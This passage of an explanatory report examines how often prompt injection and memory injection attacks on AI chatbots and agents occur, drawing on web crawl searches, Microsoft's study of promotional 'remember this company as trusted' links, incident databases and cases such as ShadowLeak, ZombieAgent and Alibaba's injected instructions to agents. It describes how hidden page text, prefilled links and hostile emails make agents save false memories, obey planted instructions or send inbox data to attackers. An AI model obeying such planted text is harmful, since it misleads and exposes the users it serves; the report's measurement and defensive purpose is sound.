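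Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts. For GPT-5.5, the unchanged injections worked in 0.49% of tasks. If each attempt had that chance of success, 64 independent attempts would succeed at least once in

1 − 0.9951⁶⁴ ≈ 27%

of tasks. The revised attacks reached 65%, so the revisions themselves must have helped. A low success rate for the injections now on the web is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who practises on the product first.

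The study also suggests that a looser success rule can substantially raise the measured success rate. In a separate test, a judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction as success, including an attempted tool call. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injection on at least 20% of pages by that rule, but had met the attacker's full goal in only 2.05% of tasks with unchanged injections. The agent in the looser test also had instructions to finish every step without asking for confirmation, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

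### What a phrase search misses

A phrase search finds only text that resembles known attacks. It misses instructions that are reworded, disguised, translated or put in an image. It also misses pages that show the instruction only to AI agents, and private content such as shared documents, pages behind a login and emailed links that open a chatbot with a prompt already filled in. It might also miss the hidden line on the Tansy Lane page, because a polite request to record a favourite shop needn't contain any of the usual phrases.

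All these gaps make the count too low, so Khodayari and colleagues call it a lower bound on explicit text injections. Reviewers' mistakes could push the count up, but probably by far fewer injections than the search missed.

The choice of search phrases also affects what the injections seem to have in common. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of theirs tried to override the model's task, but many of their search phrases were override commands. Chen and colleagues relied partly on a classifier that didn't need fixed phrases. In their collection, only 11% of the attacks were orders to ignore earlier instructions, while 25% were attempts to give the agent a new role. About 11% of the injections there had no English label. The two studies used different categories and different sets of pages, so these figures can't be used to correct the count, but they suggest that English override phrases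 miss many injections.

Checking the missed share by hand would be impractical. Suppose someone read 10,000 random pages that contained none of the phrases and found no injections. By the rule of three, the true rate among such pages could still be as high as 300 per million, nearly 40 times the rate the search found.

### Other searches

In April 2026, Google published its own search of Common Crawl. Google looked for common phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. The search found pranks, instructions to add context to summaries, promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Google did not publish totals for any of these categories.

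Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported in March 2026 on injections in its telemetry. It described twelve cases, as well as a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it. It gave percentages for each aim of the injections but not the number of pages behind them, so readers can't calculate a rate. The company sells protection against such attacks and wrote that attackers were actively weaponising them, but it said it knew of no confirmed case of an attack like the one in the advertisement fooling a deployed ad checker.

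Other security companies have published smaller sets of examples. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports ten injections found by Forcepoint, with aims such as fraud and access key theft. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes malicious sites that impersonate real services. These reports show that some attackers have serious aims, but they don't measure how common such attackers are.

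All three larger searches found promotional injections and many instructions meant to annoy or obstruct AI systems. Irrelevant output was the most common aim in Palo Alto Networks' data (28.6%), and disruption was similarly the most common in Khodayari and colleagues' data. Google described the injections as unsophisticated and, like Khodayari and colleagues, found few attempts at data theft. The searches overlap, so their findings can't simply be added together. For example, Palo Alto Networks and Khodayari and colleagues both print an instruction to repeat the word "cabbage" five million times.

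The two studies differ on how destructive and how well hidden the injections are. Palo Alto Networks classed 14.2% of its cases as attempts to destroy data, whereas destructive commands and similar instructions made up only 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' injections. A security company's telemetry may contain more malicious sites than a general crawl, which could explain the difference. Palo Alto Networks found that 37.8% of injections were in plain view. Among the injections in page elements that Khodayari and colleagues could still find in January, only 8% were visible. This may be partly because Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background fell below the accessibility standard for comfortable reading. People can still read much of such text.

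Google also repeated its search on several versions of the archive and reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the totals, readers can't tell how significant this growth is. A rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance. A rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be hard to explain by chance, but a single large site could produce it by adding one line to all its pages. Page and host counts for each month would help distinguish these possibilities.

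## Security telemetry and incident records

Searching the web can find planted instructions but can't show whether they reached anyone. Security companies have some evidence of this, because their products scan the emails people receive and the links they click. In February 2026, Microsoft published a study that looked for memory injection in records from such scans.

### Microsoft's study of AI links in email

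Most major chatbots accept links that open them with a prompt already filled in, like the ones Tenable tested on ChatGPT. Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts meant to influence a chatbot's memory for promotional purposes (Microsoft gives the figure as both "50" and "over 50" in its post). The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

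A typical prompt asked the chatbot to summarise an article and to remember the company as a trusted source. Companies put links containing these prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and some links also arrived by email. The shop Tansy Lane could add such a button to its page on pruning roses. If Mina clicked it, she would get her summary, and her chatbot might also save the shop as an authority on gardening. The instruction would reach the model as part of Mina's own message, so a defence that marks web pages and documents as outside text might not apply to it.

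The evidence about who made these attempts is unusually good. Microsoft reports that every case involved a real business, one of them a security vendor. It also traced the technique to free tools, including a ready-made code package and website plugins. Their promoters advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory", so a company that installed one probably knew what it was for.

Microsoft did not report how many people received or clicked the links, how many chatbots saved an entry, or how many later answers changed. The 50 is a count of distinct prompts, each of which could have reached a few people or millions. Microsoft also didn't say how many links it had reviewed, so readers can't calculate a rate. It wrote that effectiveness varied between chatbots and over time, but gave no figures. The post's most alarming example is a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to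 a fictitious vendor that his manipulated chatbot recommended.

### What click records could add

Microsoft also published three search queries that security teams can run on their own organisation's records of emails, Microsoft Teams messages and clicks. The click query works for customers who use Safe Links, a Microsoft service that checks links when people click them. It lists everyone who opened a chatbot link whose prompt contained at least one of seven words, such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". The sample queries cover a week, and teams can extend them to 30 days.

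If Microsoft published the total for all its customers, readers would know roughly how often people opened these links. The total would still leave out many clicks on web page buttons. Those clicks are more likely to appear in browser histories or the logs of an employer's web proxy, which Microsoft suggests searching in a similar way. A click also doesn't show that the chatbot saved anything, because the user might have been signed out or had memory turned off.

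Keyword matching produces both false negatives and false positives. The query would wrongly match a teacher's link asking a chatbot to explain how human memory works, or a library's link asking it to cite its sources. It would also match a security newsletter that quoted a promotional link as a warning, the same kind of false alarm that Google encountered in its web search.

Microsoft's queries would also miss some real attempts. They don't search for "always" or "from now on", though Microsoft advises users to watch for both in prompts. They would miss most prompts in other languages and links to chatbots that aren't on Microsoft's list.

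Even a small rate of false alarms matters when real attempts are rare. Suppose 10,000 clicked links contain a prompt and 50 of them are promotional injections. If the query catches 80% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the other links, it returns 40 real attempts and about 100 harmless links. Reporting all 140 as attacks would give nearly three times the true number of attempts, even though the query missed ten of them.

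As in the web searches, the choice of keywords may have shaped the findings. Microsoft reports that all the prompts it found contained commands such as "remember" or "in future conversations", but it doesn't explain how it picked them out from the other links. If it used keywords like the ones in its queries, it was unlikely to find prompts without such commands.

### From a planted instruction to harm

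A planted instruction has to pass through several steps before it harms anyone, and different parties can see different steps. The table traces Tansy Lane's link in an email newsletter through these steps.

| Step | In Mina's case | Who could have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | The shop writes the instruction into a link | The shop, and anyone who crawls its public pages |
| Delivered | The newsletter reaches Mina's inbox | Her email provider or its security company |
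| Opened | She clicks the link | A link-checking service, her browser, her employer's network, the chatbot provider |
| Processed | The chatbot reads the instruction | The chatbot provider |
| Written | The chatbot saves the false entry | The chatbot provider, and Mina if her memory page shows it |
| Retrieved | A later conversation brings up the entry | The chatbot provider, and sometimes Mina if the chatbot displays its sources |
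| Acted on | The reply lists Tansy Lane first | The chatbot provider and Mina |
| Harm | She pays too much for secateurs | Mina, the shop and her bank |

An exposure occurs when the chatbot processes the instruction. Microsoft's study covers the planting and delivery of instructions, and its click query would also show whether users opened the links. Evidence of the later stages, from processing to retrieval, depends largely on the chatbot provider's records.

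Harm is hard to recognise even for the people who have a record of it. Mina's bank would see an ordinary purchase. Mina would see a reply that seemed helpful, and to recognise the harm, she would have to discover that the secateurs were cheaper elsewhere and that a false memory had influenced the recommendation. The provider could connect the reply to the memory but usually wouldn't know what she bought.

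Providers could fill the largest gap by logging what triggered each memory write. For each new entry, the log would record whether the user typed the request, whether a link supplied the prompt, and which documents or web pages were in the model's input. The provider could then count the entries written when the input included outside text and have someone review a sample of them.

It is important to record whether a link supplied the prompt. Otherwise a keyword search of users' messages, like the one Dash and colleagues ran, would count a click on a promotional button as an explicit request from the user.

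A log of this kind couldn't prove what caused an entry. It would show that the Tansy Lane page was in the input when the chatbot saved the shop as Mina's favourite, but the chatbot might have inferred her preference from something she had typed. The provider could check by rerunning the conversation several times with and without the page, much as a manual tester uses a control. If a system builds memories in the background from many chats, an entry may have no single trigger, and the log would have to list all the chats that contributed.

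Microsoft runs both an email security service and Copilot, so it is unusually well placed, at least in principle, to compare clicks on links that open Copilot with the memories saved immediately afterwards. Its post reports no such comparison, and rules on the use of customers' data might prevent one.

### Why few recorded incidents prove little

The number of incidents that end up in public records depends on three things:

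recorded incidents = exposures × success per exposure × share detected

Here success means the attack led to harm, and the share detected is the proportion of harmful cases that someone noticed, traced to a prompt injection and reported. The invented numbers in the table show three very different situations that each produce five recorded incidents.

| Situation | Exposures | Success per exposure | People harmed | Share detected | Recorded incidents |
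|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attempts | 100 | 50% | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Weak attacks | 100,000 | 0.05% | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Poor detection | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

Someone who knew only that there had been five incidents couldn't tell these situations apart. She might conclude that chatbots' defences were working well when few people had attacked them, or when 50,000 people had been harmed and hardly anyone had noticed.

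A lot of harm can also occur without any recorded incidents. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, zero recorded incidents only rules out an expected number above about three, at 95% confidence. If one harmful case in a thousand is recorded, three expected incidents correspond to about 3,000 people harmed.

The share of attacks detected probably varies greatly by type. People notice quickly when they lose access to an account, but a slightly biased recommendation looks like ordinary personalisation. Public records therefore probably underrepresent attacks that are hard to notice, which would include most memory injections used for promotion.

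Researchers could estimate the number of undetected cases by comparing two separate lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider finds 40 harmful entries in its logs and users independently report 30, with six entries on both lists. Users therefore reported 6 of the 40 entries in the logs, or 15%. If they reported the same share of all harmful entries, the total would be 30/0.15 = 200. The true total would probably be higher, because the most blatant entries are the most likely to appear on both lists.

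### Incident databases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* puts the number of companies in Microsoft's study at over 50. Microsoft had counted over 50 prompts from 31 companies, so the entry's figure is more than 60% too high. The OECD marks the summary as AI-generated and warns that the monitor's information does not represent its official views. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* reported the figures correctly.

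The entry's classification is a more serious problem. An incident involves actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor classed the study as an incident on the grounds that Microsoft had "tracked actual attempts" and identified the organisations behind them. But an attempt isn't harm, and Microsoft reported no affected users, so on the published evidence the study describes a hazard. A researcher who counted the monitor's incidents without reading them would include the study as a case of actual harm.

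MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, separates research results and tests from real incidents. It has graded the maturity of each technique since September 2025, according to its *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The catalogue also labels its case studies as exercises or incidents.

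PromptRiskDB's *Memory*, a May 2026 third-party copy of the catalogue's entry on memory attacks, gives the grade as "demonstrated". It lists two case studies, both labelled as exercises. One is Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT through a shared document. The other, AIKatz, is mainly about computer memory. Researchers extracted login tokens from the memory used by chatbot desktop apps, which would let an attacker impersonate the user and interfere with her conversations. Only Rehberger's case is a clear example of memory injection as defined here. The copy dates his exercise to February 2024, although he began his tests after OpenAI released the memory feature in April.

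The copy still gave this grade three months after Microsoft's study. MITRE may not have processed the study yet, but it is also unclear whether "realized" would fit, because Microsoft described the companies as legitimate businesses and "not threat actors" and did not show that any attempt had succeeded. A change of grade would show only that someone had used the technique in an incident, not how often it worked. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense reported in May 2026 that the catalogue had moved to monthly releases and that the project had helped produce a first rapid response report on an emerging incident, so delays may shorten.

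Security companies' severity ratings need similar care. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, rates the injections it finds on web pages from low to critical. Its *Fooling AI Agents* bases these ratings on what the attacker wanted, because defenders have limited visibility into which attacks succeed. An instruction to delete a database would therefore count as critical even if every AI agent ignored it.

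### Confirmed cases and patched flaws

In the clearest case of harm to consumers, attackers took over Instagram accounts in 2026 by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta’s own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) describes how the chatbot sent a verification code to the attacker's address and then offered to reset the password. The affected accounts included those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, according to the news site 404 Media, which first reported the flaw. Meta confirmed that it had fixed the problem.

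The attackers didn't need to hide instructions or use unusual wording, although The Indian Express calls this a prompt injection. They asked for a change the chatbot had the power to make, and nothing required them to prove they owned the account. An ordinary web form without that check would have had the same weakness. The case shows that giving a chatbot control over accounts can cause real harm, but it is poor evidence about indirect injection and did not involve long-term memory.

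Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was also manipulated through direct prompting. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that users bypassed Rufus's restrictions between late 2025 and early 2026 and used it as a free general-purpose chatbot. Researchers also got it to list places to buy dangerous chemicals. In these cases the user was the attacker, and the harm likely fell on Amazon or third parties.

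The same article shows that incident reports can be false. Viral posts claimed that McDonald's support bot had debugged computer code, and one story drew 1.6 million views. A source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. Chipotle, the subject of a nearly identical story a month earlier, said that the image was Photoshopped and that its bot couldn't write code. False reports like these raise the count of recorded incidents without any exposure, a source of error that the simple model above omits.

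The best-documented cases of attacks on ChatGPT through outside content are flaws that researchers found and reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes two that Radware found. In ShadowLeak, a single hostile email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send private information from the user's inbox to an attacker. OpenAI restricted the web addresses that ChatGPT could open, and Radware then found a workaround called ZombieAgent. Radware reported it in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

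The article names no victims of either attack, which is weak evidence that there were none. In ShadowLeak, the data left directly from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or her employer's network couldn't detect it, and OpenAI was most likely to have useful records. A fix shows that a company considered a flaw worth repairing, but not whether anyone other than the researchers had used it.

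In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted to attempting a prompt injection. A developer using the company's command-line tool found that some ordinary requests returned instructions for his AI agent to provide details such as his login name, his IP address and the agent's own operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that he repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the response came from Alibaba's servers. He also got normal errors again when he slightly changed the text identifying the tool, which served as a useful control.

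One other user on the forum couldn't reproduce the behaviour, which might have led readers to doubt the developer if Alibaba hadn't confirmed that it sent the instructions. The company said they were a measure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop sending them. Its statement confirms who made the attempt, but not whether the attempt obtained any information. The developer supplied none, there is no evidence that any other agent did, and Alibaba hasn't said whether it received any. The target was an agent used for programming and cloud services, not a consumer chatbot.

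Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes prompt injection tools advertised on criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools insert hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. The adverts show that someone expects to find buyers, but not that the tools work or that customers have used them successfully. Proofpoint writes that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation, and suggests that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people remains effective. If that speculative explanation is right, there are few incidents because criminals have made few attempts. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), also from a security company, puts the number of attested victims of prompt injection so far at only a handful.

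None of these cases documents a real user suffering a loss because of a memory injection in a consumer chatbot. Microsoft's study provides the closest evidence of attempts, and Rehberger's tests provide the closest evidence about the technique. These records are also least likely to include subtle harms, such as those a false shopping preference would cause.

### The case for sharing provider data

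Providers could answer several questions that outside testers can't. For example, a count of suspicious memory writes would have informed Google's dispute with Rehberger over his Gemini attack. But providers have a reason to publish only favourable figures, which is the main argument for mandatory reporting.

A rule that required reports only of confirmed harm would achieve little for memory injection. Providers and users could comply fully and report nothing, because the provider rarely learns that a user lost money and the user rarely learns that a false memory caused the loss. Regular counts of the steps that precede harm would be more useful. A provider might publish how many memories its chatbot saved each month while outside text was in its input, how many of those someone reviewed, and how many turned out to be injected.

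The main objection to keeping and reviewing conversations is privacy. Anyone who reviews a suspicious entry has to read part of a private conversation, and keeping more conversations gives thieves more to steal. A five-month experiment by the security company Dragos suggests the risk of theft is real. Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and web addresses, then watched for anyone trying to use them. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, data from at least three providers had leaked. Outsiders stole a couple of hundred of the fake keys and tested some within hours. Dragos also found that some providers appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings, and that a setting meant to prevent all storage did not always work.

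The experiment covered companies that host or resell access to models, so it doesn't show how well the makers of the major chatbots protect their logs. But the experiment is still a good reason to keep conversations out of any shared database. Most of the useful figures are totals, which a provider can publish without releasing anyone's messages. The provider could merge very small counts with others so that nobody could identify the users behind them. It would still have to store some extra information, but a label such as "web page" or "link" is much less sensitive than the full text.

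Published figures could also help attackers. They could use a table of success rates for different wordings to choose the most effective one. Monthly totals by broad route, such as links, documents and web pages, would be much less useful to them, especially if published a few months late. Attackers can already test wordings on their own accounts, so the additional help would probably be small. Security teams need examples of current attacks to recognise them, and providers could share those privately.

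Mandatory counts could also discourage providers from looking for injections. A company that checked every memory would find more injections than a company that checked hardly any, and might seem less safe. To prevent this, each report would need to include the number of entries reviewed and the judge's error rates. When injections are rare, even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. If one new memory in 10,000 came from an injection and an automated judge wrongly flagged one harmless memory in 1,000, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. People would have to check a sample of the flagged entries before relying on the total.

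Outside researchers could test these reports with a version of Dragos's method. They could recruit volunteers, plant harmless, traceable false entries in their chatbots' memories, and then ask the provider how many its log review had found. If it had found 12 of 60, the estimated detection rate for such entries would be 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 12% to 32%.
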